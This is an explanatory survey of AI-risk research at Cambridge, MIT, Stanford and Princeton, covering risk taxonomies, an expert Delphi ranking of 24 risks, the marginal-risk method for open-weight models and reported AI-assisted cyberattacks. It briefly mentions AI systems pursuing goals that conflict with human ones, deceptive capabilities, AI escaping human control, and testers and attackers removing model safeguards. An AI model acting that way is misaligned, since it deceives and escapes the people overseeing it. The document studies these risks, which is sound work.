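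The approach combines three ideas. Transhumanists value people becoming more than human, with longer lives and greater minds. Total utilitarians want as much well-being as possible in the universe, so they think a future with more happy beings is better. Strong longtermists hold that in some situations people ought to choose whatever is best for the very distant future. Together these ideas imply that it would be a disaster if humanity never developed the technology to fill space with happy beings. Cremer and Kemp point out that, on Nick Bostrom's original definition, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress would count as an existential catastrophe, as would extinction in a nuclear war.

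Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people share this view. In one survey, 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories to which utilitarianism belongs. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association, 90% were men. The second figure is weak evidence because it describes one association, not the people who research existential risk. Cremer and Kemp accept that an unpopular moral view may be correct, but they object to letting a single unusual view shape research on behalf of everyone.

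Cremer and Kemp also found the methods too narrow. Other scholars had suggested analysing a catastrophe by its hazard, people's vulnerability to it and their exposure. An earthquake, for example, kills more people where buildings are weak and cities are crowded. By May 2021, the paper that proposed this approach had 24 citations, while two of Bostrom's had 1,046 combined. Cremer and Kemp recommended studying how humanity might die out separately from the ethics of what its future should contain, learning from established risk assessment, recruiting more varied researchers and giving the public a say in policy.

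Cremer described the paper's reception in a forum post, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*. EA (effective altruism) is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has supplied many of the field's researchers and donors. Cremer wrote that senior scholars had tried to stop the paper's publication for fear of offending funders. Several grant-makers replied that they would not punish such criticism.

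Some readers defended the paper, but others thought it covered too much and asserted several points without arguing for them. One critic said it ignored the difficulty of including future generations in democratic decisions. This is a good objection, because people not yet born have the most at stake in human extinction but cannot vote or join a citizens' panel. Cremer and Kemp's charge of elitism is also too easy to make, because they borrow a definition of an elite that would fit most expert committees, namely a group with decision-making power that random selection would be unlikely to produce.

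Their strongest point is about priorities. A researcher can work out how to track chips without any opinion on transhumanism. But if a nuclear war killed two billion people and the survivors rebuilt, a strong longtermist might consider that far less important than even a small chance of extinction from AI, while someone mainly concerned with people alive today might disagree. A centre that divides its staff between nuclear weapons and AI has to take some position on this, even if only implicitly.

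The argument continued at Cambridge. *Exploring Futures for the Science of Global Risk* (Beard, Cooke and colleagues, 2023) sets out different directions the field could take. Kemp and others from CSER wrote it with co-authors who included a member of the Red Cross and Red Crescent federation, though most of the group worked at universities. Cremer and Kemp republished their critique, *Democratising Risk*, in 2024 as a chapter of *An Anthology of Global Risk*, which also contains Avin and colleagues' classification of catastrophes.

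## MIT: listing and ranking every kind of AI risk

Researchers at MIT FutureTech think people should list every proposed AI risk before deciding which matter most. Human extinction, biased lending and phone scams all go on the same list. If the list is complete and neutral, the ranking doesn't start out favouring anyone's particular concern.

An organisation with limited money has to deal with some risks first, and it can only rank the risks it has listed. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) reviewed 74 documents on AI risk and found that the average framework covered only 8 of 24 kinds of risk, while the most thorough covered 20. A company that copied a typical framework would therefore overlook two-thirds of them.

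People also use the same words for different problems. "Privacy" can refer to the risk that a model leaks personal details from its training data, or the risk that a government spies on its citizens. So two committees could both promise to protect privacy and then do unrelated work.

Oxford's initiative starts from the most capable systems, and Cambridge's CSER starts from catastrophes. MIT's list is broader, and includes both a program that wrongly stops someone's welfare benefits and an engineered pathogen. Which to deal with first has to depend on how likely and how severe each harm is. The list doesn't include that information, so the MIT group later asked 272 experts to provide it.

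### How the team built the Repository

The AI Risk Repository is a public database of risks copied from other people's frameworks. FutureTech built it with psychologists at the University of Queensland and other collaborators, using a grant from Coefficient Giving. They did a systematic review, a method common in medicine in which researchers set their search rules in advance so that they cannot pick only the studies they like.

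In April 2024 the team searched an academic database and seven preprint servers for documents that classified AI risks. Together with citation searches and experts' suggestions, this produced 17,288 records. That was too many to read, so two reviewers used software that learned from their decisions and moved promising records up the queue. They stopped once they had seen 50 irrelevant records in a row and met some other conditions, after screening 7,945 records. This method nearly missed one of four papers that the team already considered essential, because the software ranked it several thousand places down, but a second model found it within two records.

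The reviewers checked 91 documents in full and accepted 43. Colleagues then copied out each category of risk as the document presented it. The first version of the database, in 2024, held more than 700 risks. By March 2025 the team had accepted 22 of 44 further recommended documents, which brought the total to 65 documents and more than 1,600 risks. By December it had accepted nine more, out of 78 recommendations. The version published in the journal *Patterns* in 2026 has 1,725 risks from 74 documents.

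These totals count entries, so if ten frameworks mention privacy, the database gains ten entries. Much of the growth reflects how many people now write lists of AI risks, and all but five of the documents appeared after 2020. The additions since 2024 also depend on what people happened to recommend, because the team has relied on suggestions and has not reported repeating the full search.

### Sorting risks by cause and by harm

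Some frameworks explain how a risk arises and others describe the harm it does. Slattery and colleagues could not fit both into one system, so they made two.

For the causal taxonomy, a coder answers three questions about each entry:

- Did a human or an AI system cause the harm?
- Was the harm an expected or an unexpected result of pursuing a goal?
- Did it arise before or after deployment?

Each question also has an "other" option for mixed or unclear cases. The team took deployment to mean use by end users and not just by developers, so harm from a model that only a company's developers were using would count as pre-deployment.

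The domain taxonomy sorts entries by the type of hazard or harm.

| Domain | Subdomains |
|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination; toxic content; unequal performance across groups |
| Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; attacks on AI systems |
| Misinformation | False information; loss of a shared sense of reality |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale; cyberattacks and weapons; fraud and scams |
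| Human–computer interaction | Overreliance; loss of human agency |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Concentration of power; inequality and worse jobs; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones; dangerous capabilities; unreliability; lack of transparency; AI welfare; multi-agent risks |

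If a framework lists the risk that someone could use a language model to write fake news for political gain, coders record the cause as human, intentional and post-deployment. The risk could belong under either misinformation or misuse, but coders have to choose the single most relevant subdomain, which here is disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale.

If a chatbot instead invents the same false story when a voter asks an innocent question, the causal code becomes AI, unintentional, post-deployment, and the subdomain becomes false information. Voters might read the same sentences in both cases, but the remedies differ because catching propagandists would not make the chatbot more accurate.

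A biased lending model is harder to code. One framework might attribute the bias to developers choosing poor training data, which coders would label human, unintentional and pre-deployment. Another might say that the model treats some applicants unfairly, which they would label AI, unintentional and post-deployment. Coders follow each framework's wording and do not investigate what happened, so the database can list the same bias under two different causes.

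The frameworks attributed 42% of the risks to AI systems and 38% to humans. Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators could address the first group with technical standards and the second with training requirements. But the percentages partly reflect the frameworks' wording, which undermines this use of them, and the team admits that many harms come from people and AI systems together. Usually one person coded each entry, and the team has not tested whether outsiders would choose the same codes.

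### Two earlier taxonomies with different aims

The MIT team adapted both of its taxonomies from older ones with narrower purposes.

In *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, sorts the ways an AI system could become dangerous into eight pathways. Each pathway combines a period, before or after deployment, with one of four causes: someone makes the system dangerous on purpose, someone does so by mistake, its environment makes it dangerous, or it becomes dangerous by itself. An engineer could try to block each pathway, but the pathways provide little information about who would get hurt or how badly.

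Laura Weidinger and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, grouped risks by type of harm. Their *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (2022) covers six areas, including hate speech, misinformation and environmental damage. It suits a developer preparing to release a chatbot. When the MIT team tried to classify its whole database with this taxonomy, many entries did not fit, especially those about unsafe AI systems, security attacks and races between developers, so the team added categories for them.

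The Cambridge classification of catastrophes by Avin and colleagues helps planners find precautions that would work against several disasters at once. MIT's domains are less useful for that because they place a cyberattack on ports far from the loss of crops to climate change, although both could leave people hungry.

MIT's list gives unfair discrimination and unequal performance separate subdomains, but puts malware, autonomous weapons and engineered pathogens together in one. These groupings hardly matter for classifying risks, but they affect a ranking because a broad category includes more ways for something to go terribly wrong and so tends to look more dangerous than a narrow one.

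### What the counts show about neglected risks

More than three-quarters of the documents discuss AI system safety, and a similar share discuss socioeconomic and environmental harm. Only two documents (3%) mention AI welfare, the question of whether AI systems might deserve moral concern. Multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact, appear in 7%. For example, trading programs could react to one another's mistakes and crash a market.

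Frameworks also cover harms after deployment (62% of the risks) much more than harms before it (13%). Slattery and colleagues warn that this could obscure threats that arise during development. Oxford's researchers have a similar worry about how companies use their own models internally.

A low count means that general frameworks tend to leave a risk out, but researchers may still be studying it. The team excluded documents about a single category of risk, a rule it added after registering its plan. For example, *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), by Robert Long and colleagues, is entirely about one of the two rarest subjects and is not among the 74 documents.

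The counts also don't show whether catastrophic risk is neglected, because the widely covered safety domain includes both AI systems that turn against people and ordinary software that makes mistakes.

The MIT group has since used its categories to map reported AI incidents and governance documents such as laws and standards. The maps let readers compare the harms people report with the harms that rules address. They are less useful for catastrophes, because incident reports only cover events that have already happened.

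### Asking 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) ranks the risks using the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their answers. Anonymity reduces the influence of famous names, and repeated rounds help clear up disagreements caused by misread definitions. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025. It began with 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 completed every round.

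Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of experts per risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, for example 60 to "substantial", 30 to "severe" and 10 to "catastrophic". The scale covered ten kinds of harm, three of which appear here.

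| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor violations |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
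| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

Experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new safeguards specific to AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make sensible, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

With business as usual, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. These five had the highest average severity:

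| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

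The order within this group means very little, since only 0.05 points separate first place from fifth. The categories also overlap. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception or weapon design, whether the harm comes from misuse or accident, while "weapons and cyberattacks" covers deliberate use by people. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system that helped someone make a bioweapon could belong in both.

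Even with mitigations, five of the 24 risks had a chance of catastrophe above 10%. The chance was 12% each for dangerous capabilities, for weapons and cyberattacks, and for environmental harm, and 11% each for concentration of power and for inequality and unemployment. No risk fell below 5%. The chance of catastrophe from AI that pursues its own goals fell by eight percentage points to 9%.

These reductions are hard to interpret. The second scenario did not specify any policies, so each expert could imagine a different set. Some risks may have fallen furthest because experts thought them easier to fix, or only because they started higher.

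Readers also cannot add the 18 risks together. If they were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be about 85%. But Saeri and colleagues warn that the catastrophes are probably correlated, and they did not ask for a combined estimate. A single AI-assisted cyberattack could count under several headings.

The team also asked every expert to choose the three risks that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by concentration of power with 23.5%. Overreliance on AI came eighth here but only twentieth for severity, perhaps because the severity scale is poorly suited to harms such as people slowly losing the ability to think for themselves.

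Experts considered AI users and the wider public most vulnerable to nearly all the risks. They gave most of the responsibility to governments, regulators, standards bodies and the developers of general-purpose AI. Among those who disagreed, one argued that holding regulators responsible for AI fraud was like holding judges responsible for crime. Another thought users should bear more of the blame, since a knife maker who had to prevent every stabbing would end up selling blunt knives. Information, finance and national security looked the most exposed of 14 economic sectors.

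AI welfare was on the list, but the experts could not rank it meaningfully because none of the ten kinds of harm applied to AI systems themselves. Some experts rated harm to humans instead. The team left AI welfare out of its main charts and cautioned against taking its low scores to mean that it does not matter.

### Who the experts were

The team emailed researchers and practitioners from its own database, asked participants to nominate colleagues, advertised through professional networks and let people volunteer through a public form. Of the 826 people it invited by email or through a colleague's nomination, 163 (20%) took part. Participants needed two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions.

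People who already worry about AI are more likely to volunteer for a long survey about its dangers. Panel members may also worry most about the risks they have chosen to study, which were the ones they rated. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge both problems, which would probably push the estimates up. The panel was also 68% male, and of those who gave a region, 79% came from Europe or North America and only two people came from Africa.

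The study's 188 authors, many of whom were on the panel, include Marta Ziosi of Oxford's AI governance initiative, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, and researchers at Harvard, Stanford and Princeton. The survey is not independent evidence that these centres chose the right subjects, because some of their staff helped produce it.

Knowing a lot about AI risk does not make someone good at forecasting. In earlier research, experts often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate predictions did. Saeri and colleagues say their results broadly match those of forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", but this is a loose standard under which estimates of 2% and 20% would match. Forecasters in tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, but for a much higher threshold of about 800 million deaths.

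### A million deaths or $100 billion

The study's headline result depends heavily on its definition of a catastrophe, which was any outcome that killed more than a million people or cost $100 billion. American government agencies typically value preventing one death at $10 million or more. By that measure, a million deaths are at least a hundred times as bad as a $100 billion loss.

One participant pointed out that if a million software engineers on $100,000 a year each lost a year's work, this would count as catastrophic, even if society as a whole was flourishing. According to another comment, AI-assisted scams had already passed the threshold, taken as $20 billion a year for five years. On that reading, the total cost of ordinary fraud could count as a catastrophe, even though it is neither a single event nor a new one.

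The lower levels have similar problems. The scale puts election interference on the same level as a loss of $10,000. A loss of $50 billion fits no level, because "severe" stops at $10 billion and "catastrophic" starts at $100 billion. The team created this gap after a trial with six experts by raising the catastrophic threshold from $10 billion, because some risks already cause more damage than that every year.

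Saeri and colleagues reply that comparing 24 such different risks requires a common scale, and that they used the best one they could find. They agree that its levels may not match across kinds of harm, and suggest that lasting global dictatorship might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They call 10% a point of reference, not an objective limit, and say that small changes to the scale could move some risks across that mark. They recommend a separate study to agree on a better scale.

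This is a fair defence of using a scale, but it does not justify the headline. The finding that 18 of 24 risks reached 10% shows that people who study these risks take the possibility of enormous harm within five years seriously, and see it in many areas, including some that specialists in catastrophe rarely study. It does not show that they expect 18 different ways for AI to kill a million people, because each expert gave one set of probabilities per risk, covering all ten kinds of harm. Nobody can work out, for example, how much of the 12% for environmental harm refers to mass death and how much to expensive damage.

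The public summary, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, goes further and argues that most established risk-management systems would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable" and require action. But an average of opinions about a mixture of deaths, financial losses and damage to democracy is not comparable with the British nuclear limits discussed earlier. Those limits concern the chance of death, which engineers can estimate partly from the records of real equipment.

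Some experts also asked what to compare the harm with, which the scale did not specify. One asked whether to count the total damage or only the difference from a world without AI. The example was a medical formula that misjudges some patients' kidney function and so keeps them off transplant lists. If those patients' insurance would not have paid for a better test anyway, it is unclear how many of their deaths to blame on the formula.

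### Who uses the lists

Governments and companies also write lists of AI risks. The 74 documents in the Repository include frameworks from the US standards agency NIST, a Chinese standards committee, IBM and the insurer Allianz. An insurer needs to know what it might have to pay for, and a standards body needs definitions that many companies can share.

Slattery and colleagues suggest several uses for their list. Developers could go through the 24 subdomains before releasing a product, auditors could use them to plan tests, and regulators could use the examples to make vague legal terms such as "harm" more precise. The team offers little evidence so far that organisations have adopted these proposals. The developers' checklist is the most convincing, because it only has to remind people that a risk exists, and it can do that even if they would file the risk under different headings.

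Businesses are an important audience for the expert ranking. MIT Sloan, the university's business school, has presented it to managers as a way to make sense of a confusing range of risks. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the Delphi study. A bank could reasonably use the results to decide which risks to examine first, but it would still have to estimate its own exposure to fraud, because the experts considered harm to the whole world. They also did not assess which safeguards work or what they cost.

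## Stanford: judging AI by the risk it adds

Some experts on MIT's panel asked whether to count all damage that involves AI or only damage that would not have happened without it. Researchers at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models and their Princeton co-authors prefer the narrower count. They think governments should restrict a model because of its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond the existing risk from search engines, other software and closed models (those whose developers do not release the trained parameters).

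The Stanford and Princeton group developed this position during a dispute over open-weight models. In October 2023 President Biden asked the Commerce Department to report on the benefits and risks of such models. The same month, researchers at MIT recommended what amounted to a ban, because they feared that people would use the models to help make biological weapons. In *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023), which Stanford HAI published that December, the group wrote that there was still very little evidence of marginal risk for many of the dangers under discussion.

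A ban on open-weight models would take away several benefits. A hospital can run such a model on its own computers, so patient records never leave the building. Outside researchers can examine how the model works and repeat one another's experiments, whereas experiments on a closed model cannot be repeated once the company retires it. A small firm can adapt an open-weight model to a language that large developers have neglected. If an attacker could get the same help from a search engine, a ban would remove these benefits while preventing almost no harm.

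*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turned the position into a method. Its 25 authors included employees of Meta, which had released the open-weight model Llama 2, and of Hugging Face, which hosts such models. Both companies had a stake in its conclusions, though the authors did not write on behalf of their employers. The idea soon spread widely, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described broad agreement that people should judge the risks of openness by comparison with the alternatives.

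### Six steps, applied to finding software flaws

The method comes from threat modelling, which computer security specialists use to work out who might attack a system and how. In one example, Kapoor and colleagues consider an attacker who uses an open-weight model to search software for flaws.

The first step is to identify the threat, including who would carry it out. Here the attacker could be a lone hacker, a small group or a team working for a state. A state already has skilled people and good tools, so a model may add less to its abilities than to a beginner's.

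The second step is to describe the risk that exists without open-weight models. Attackers have a natural advantage, since they need only one flaw while defenders have to deal with all of them. Attackers have also automated the search for flaws for years with fuzzers, programs that feed software odd inputs until it crashes.

The third step covers existing defences. Companies run the same tools on their own software and fix what they find. Some pay outsiders to report flaws, and many arrange their systems in layers so that one flaw does not expose everything.

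Evidence of marginal risk comes fourth. In early 2024 the authors knew of no case in which criminals had successfully used an open-weight model to find flaws automatically. They also gave ChatGPT and Llama 2 code with a known flaw, and both models found it. The developer of a closed model can monitor such requests, but may not be able to tell a hacker from a programmer repairing the code, because both would ask the same question.

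The fifth step is to ask how easily people could defend against any new risk. Language models had already helped a popular fuzzer test more code, and Google was using them to explain what suspicious files do.

In the sixth step, the analyst states the uncertainties and assumptions. The paper assumes that defenders will keep better tools than attackers and pay to use them, and that better models will not help attackers much more than defenders.

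They concluded that the marginal risk was low. The same six steps led them to the opposite conclusion about fake sexual images of real people, so the method does not always favour openness. People had long been able to make such images with Photoshop, but an adapted open-weight model let people with no skill make them of a particular person on an ordinary laptop, and this had already harmed victims.

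### Ordinary attacks in larger numbers

A tool can add risk without making any single attack worse. Suppose scammers send false invoices to businesses. The expected yearly loss is the number of attacks times the share that succeed times the loss from each success. The figures below are invented.

| What scammers can use | Attacks a year | Share that succeed | Loss per success | Expected yearly loss |
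|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search engines and older software | 1,000 | 2% | $50,000 | $1 million |
| The same, plus a closed model | 8,000 | 2% | $50,000 | $8 million |
| The same, plus an open-weight model | 10,000 | 2% | $50,000 | $10 million |

Together, the two models add $9 million a year to the loss, although no victim loses more than before and no scammer does anything new. Releasing the open model adds $2 million if the closed one is already on the market, but would add $9 million if the closed one did not exist and the open one alone produced 10,000 attacks. An analyst therefore has to state which baseline the release is compared with. Defences also affect the loss. Better email filters that halved the success rate would cut it from $10 million to $5 million.

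*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the increase in risk as an absolute amount rather than a percentage. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would kill far more people than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

### Seven studies and a letter to Washington

Kapoor and colleagues then used the six steps to score earlier research. They chose one study for each of seven kinds of misuse and judged whether it covered each step fully, partly or not at all. Six of the seven were incomplete.

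| Misuse | Main gap in the study |
|---|---|
| Scam emails tailored to one person | Little on how well existing email and computer protections work |
| Malware | No named attackers, and no comparison with the internet or closed models |
| Disinformation | Nothing on whether cheaper text persuades people, or what it costs to spread |
| Biological weapons | No comparison with information already online |
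| Scams using cloned voices | Little comparison with closed models or other technology |
| Sexual images of adults without consent | No comparison with closed models or tools such as Photoshop |
| Child sexual abuse images | None |

Stanford's full 2023 study found that less than 1% of the abuse material on specialised forums was photorealistic and computer-generated. Most of that came from Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator. The researchers also explained how a flood of realistic fakes could slow moderators and police looking for real children in danger.

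Four of the studies offered no evidence of marginal risk, but some had not set out to make that comparison. Kapoor and colleagues say that an incomplete study is not necessarily flawed. The exercise also covered only one study per subject, so it cannot show what the rest of the literature contained.

In March 2024, 21 researchers, many of whom had co-written the paper, advised the Commerce Department in a letter that Stanford HAI (2024) published. Writing in a personal capacity, they saw too little evidence for the department to make a decisive recommendation about open-weight models. They thought anyone who claimed that the models posed unique dangers should have to show how the models differed from search engines, Wikipedia and closed models. They considered concern about other misuse reasonable, but only the sexual images, of children and of adults, already looked to them like a significant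 added harm.

They asked the government to fund more research, require companies to disclose more, and assess marginal risk before buying AI systems. They also preferred to target later stages of distribution, such as the sites that spread abusive images. They warned against making developers liable for harm they could not easily control, because the developer of an open-weight model has little say in how others use it.

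The group had already explained in December 2023 that licensing the largest models would miss the harms it considered best documented, because image generators take far less computing power to train than the most advanced language models. This is also a problem for the Cambridge proposals on chips, although they were meant for much larger harms.

### Moving baselines and permanent releases

Critics object that the baseline moves with each release, the problem Ziosi and colleagues raised at Oxford. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, from one that includes the most dangerous models already available. Developers often don't make clear which they mean. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "slippery slope" to judge an open-weight release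 against the developer's previous one.

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the 13 organisations that had published safety frameworks referred in them, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to their competitors. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, allowed themselves to relax some precautions if a rival released a similarly capable model with weaker ones. OpenAI said it would do so only if this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and that it would still be more protective than the rival.

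Companies can rarely check that much about a competitor. Even if they could, releasing a second unsafe model may add to the harm done by the first. More people will use at least one of the two, and some harms, such as bad medical advice, increase with the number of users. Someone could also combine two models with different strengths. Williams and colleagues doubt that an aircraft manufacturer could persuade a regulator to accept weaker safety measures by pointing out that a competitor's planes had killed more people.

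A fixed baseline would solve much of this. Williams and colleagues themselves consider marginal risk a sensible measure in general, partly because catastrophes are so rare that nobody can estimate their absolute risk well. The Stanford method allows comparison with search engines and older software, a baseline that AI companies cannot shift by releasing new models. But it also allows comparison with closed models, which improve every few months. The method includes closed models so that nobody simply assumes they are safe. An assessor could report both figures, as in the invoice example.

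Fixing the baseline does not determine who has to act when many small risks add up. The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* criticises the concept for making unacceptable risks look justified. In an example adapted from the discussion there, three companies each have an independent 80% chance of causing a catastrophe, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is 99.2%. If any one company stopped, the chance would still be 96%, so each could truthfully say that its own work added only about three percentage points. The marginal-risk method does not limit the total risk, so someone has to set that limit separately.

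Another objection is that a lack of studies is not evidence of low risk. The Stanford group agrees, and warned in its summary of the paper, Stanford HAI's *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), that a minimal marginal risk today does not rule out a larger one later. In its letter, however, the group placed the burden of proof on people who wanted restrictions, which would let developers keep releasing models while researchers looked for evidence. That is a reasonable default for voice scams, where early victims would alert everyone else, but much less reassuring for an engineered pathogen, where the first convincing evidence could be an epidemic. The six steps cannot resolve the wider dispute over how much proof regulators should wait for.

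The default is even harder to defend when a decision is permanent. A government can lift an unnecessary restriction, but nobody can recall every copy of a released model that turns out to be dangerous, or ensure that every copy gets a safety update. People can also make a released model more dangerous by training it further. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore proposes new tests after significant changes. These tests would help society prepare, even though the model could not be withdrawn.

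Defenders of openness can reply that developers do not fully control closed models either, because users can bypass their safeguards. They can add that delaying a useful model does harm that nobody records. Kapoor and colleagues do not say how to weigh the benefits of releasing a model against the risks, and they acknowledge that this makes their method an incomplete guide to release decisions.

They also left out the possibility of AI systems escaping human control, which they called speculative. Their method does little to help estimate that risk. Cyberattacks existed before AI, so an analyst can estimate how much worse AI makes them. But nothing comparable to a hostile AI system existed before, so the added risk is the whole risk, which is still hard to estimate. The Stanford position is therefore much stronger on misuse than on loss of control, the danger that most worries some researchers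 at Oxford and Cambridge.

### The 2024 findings two years later

The early evidence on biology supported the Stanford group. The MIT researchers had looked at what an open-weight model could tell someone about making a dangerous pathogen, but not at what the same person could find online. OpenAI and the research organisation RAND then made that comparison. Neither found that people with a language model did significantly better than people who had only the internet.

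Those trials used models several generations older than today's, so they are weak evidence about current ones. In 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against its use in making biological and similar weapons. Williams and colleagues note that the company had not yet established whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. This shows that a leading developer could no longer confidently rule out that its model could help people make such weapons, though it does not show that the model made an attack more likely. The 2026 international report still found the added danger very uncertain.

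The evidence on hacking has changed more. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had forecast that AI would increase the number and impact of attacks up to 2027, mainly by improving familiar methods, and that capable open models would probably make it easier to build tools for such attacks. In November 2026 it reported a "marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agents worked faster than human attackers, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run. But none of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks the agency had seen.

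As the invoice example shows, AI adds risk if it lets criminals make many more ordinary attacks and enough of them succeed. The words "not novel" therefore don't support the low marginal risk that Kapoor and colleagues found in 2024. Their conclusion was a fair account of what people knew then, but it no longer describes AI-assisted hacking as a whole.

It is less clear how much of the increase comes from open-weight models. The NCSC mentioned attackers who used cheap open models and others who bought illegally resold access to commercial ones. In November 2025, Anthropic disrupted an espionage campaign that had used Anthropic's closed model, so keeping the weights private does not prevent misuse. But it let the company notice the attackers and intervene, which the developer of an open-weight model usually cannot do.

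The evidence for the assumptions in the sixth step is mixed. AI has helped defenders, as the authors expected. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the maintainers of the widely used Linux operating system fixed more than a thousand flaws in its core in one month. But David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automatic defences are not yet reliable enough.

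The balance could shift further. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the British institute AISI, now called the AI Security Institute, describes a test on a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every completed run, whereas the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. OpenAI's customers cannot simply do that, but people can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) puts such models 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. If that gap holds, anyone might be able to download a model with similar abilities during 2027.

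Researchers now have better ways to measure the difference. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates the risk from particular crimes, such as ransomware attacks on small businesses, first assuming that criminals make no significant use of AI and then assuming that they all use it fully. But in November 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* still found that most evaluations of open-weight models did not systematically compare a model with existing tools. The Stanford group was right about this gap in the evidence, and it remains after nearly three years of further releases.

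### The rest of Stanford

The Center for Research on Foundation Models is part of HAI, which covers much more than AI risk. In May 2026 the university merged HAI with Stanford Data Science, which ran a large computing cluster and research centres in fields such as astrophysics and sustainability. According to Stanford University's *Stanford merges AI and data science efforts under single institute*, the new institute keeps HAI's name and its network of more than 400 scholars. Its director is James Landay, a computer scientist who helped found HAI.

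The merged institute's three priorities are scientific discovery, education and the effects of AI on society. Landay wants to replace some traditional five-person laboratories with teams of 20 to 30 academics, engineers and designers. In Stanford HAI's *Why Stanford Is Restructuring For AI’s Next Era* (2026), he also commits the institute to open data, open code and open models, and argues that nobody can tell whether an AI system is safe without knowing what is in it.

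This commitment fits the marginal-risk position. Academics need open-weight models for experiments that companies do not allow on closed ones, so restricting open models would limit some of their research. That gives them a reason to ask for strong evidence before any restriction, though it does not make their method wrong. HAI's corporate members also have interests in how governments regulate AI.

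HAI's policy work extends to frontier AI. In September 2026, Rob Reich, one of its associate directors, and Deirdre Mulligan of Berkeley advised California on putting its frontier AI transparency law into practice. Their advice covered what developers should disclose about their most advanced models, whether or not they release the weights.

Smaller groups at Stanford study catastrophe more directly. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, led by the historian of technology Paul Edwards and the infectious disease specialist Stephen Luby, has supported student research on pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and AI. It covers a range of risks closer to CSER's at Cambridge than to HAI's. Students also run Stanford AI Alignment, which introduces newcomers to research on keeping advanced AI under human control.

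## Princeton: AI as a normal technology

Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote the Stanford paper on marginal risk, is a doctoral candidate at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, which the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan directs. The two first set out their view of AI in April 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They expect AI to be a transformative technology like electricity or the internet, and to take decades to transform the economy. They also think people can keep control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. Narayanan discussed this view on The Ezra Klein Show in *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026).

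The word "normal" has drawn criticism. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions whether the word fits a future that Narayanan seemed to describe, in which chief executives could leave most big decisions to AI. Watters (2026) also objects to the word in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk for a series critical of AI in education. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world. They meant only to reject the picture of AI as a separate, superintelligent species, and they do not expect AI's effects to be small or easy to predict.

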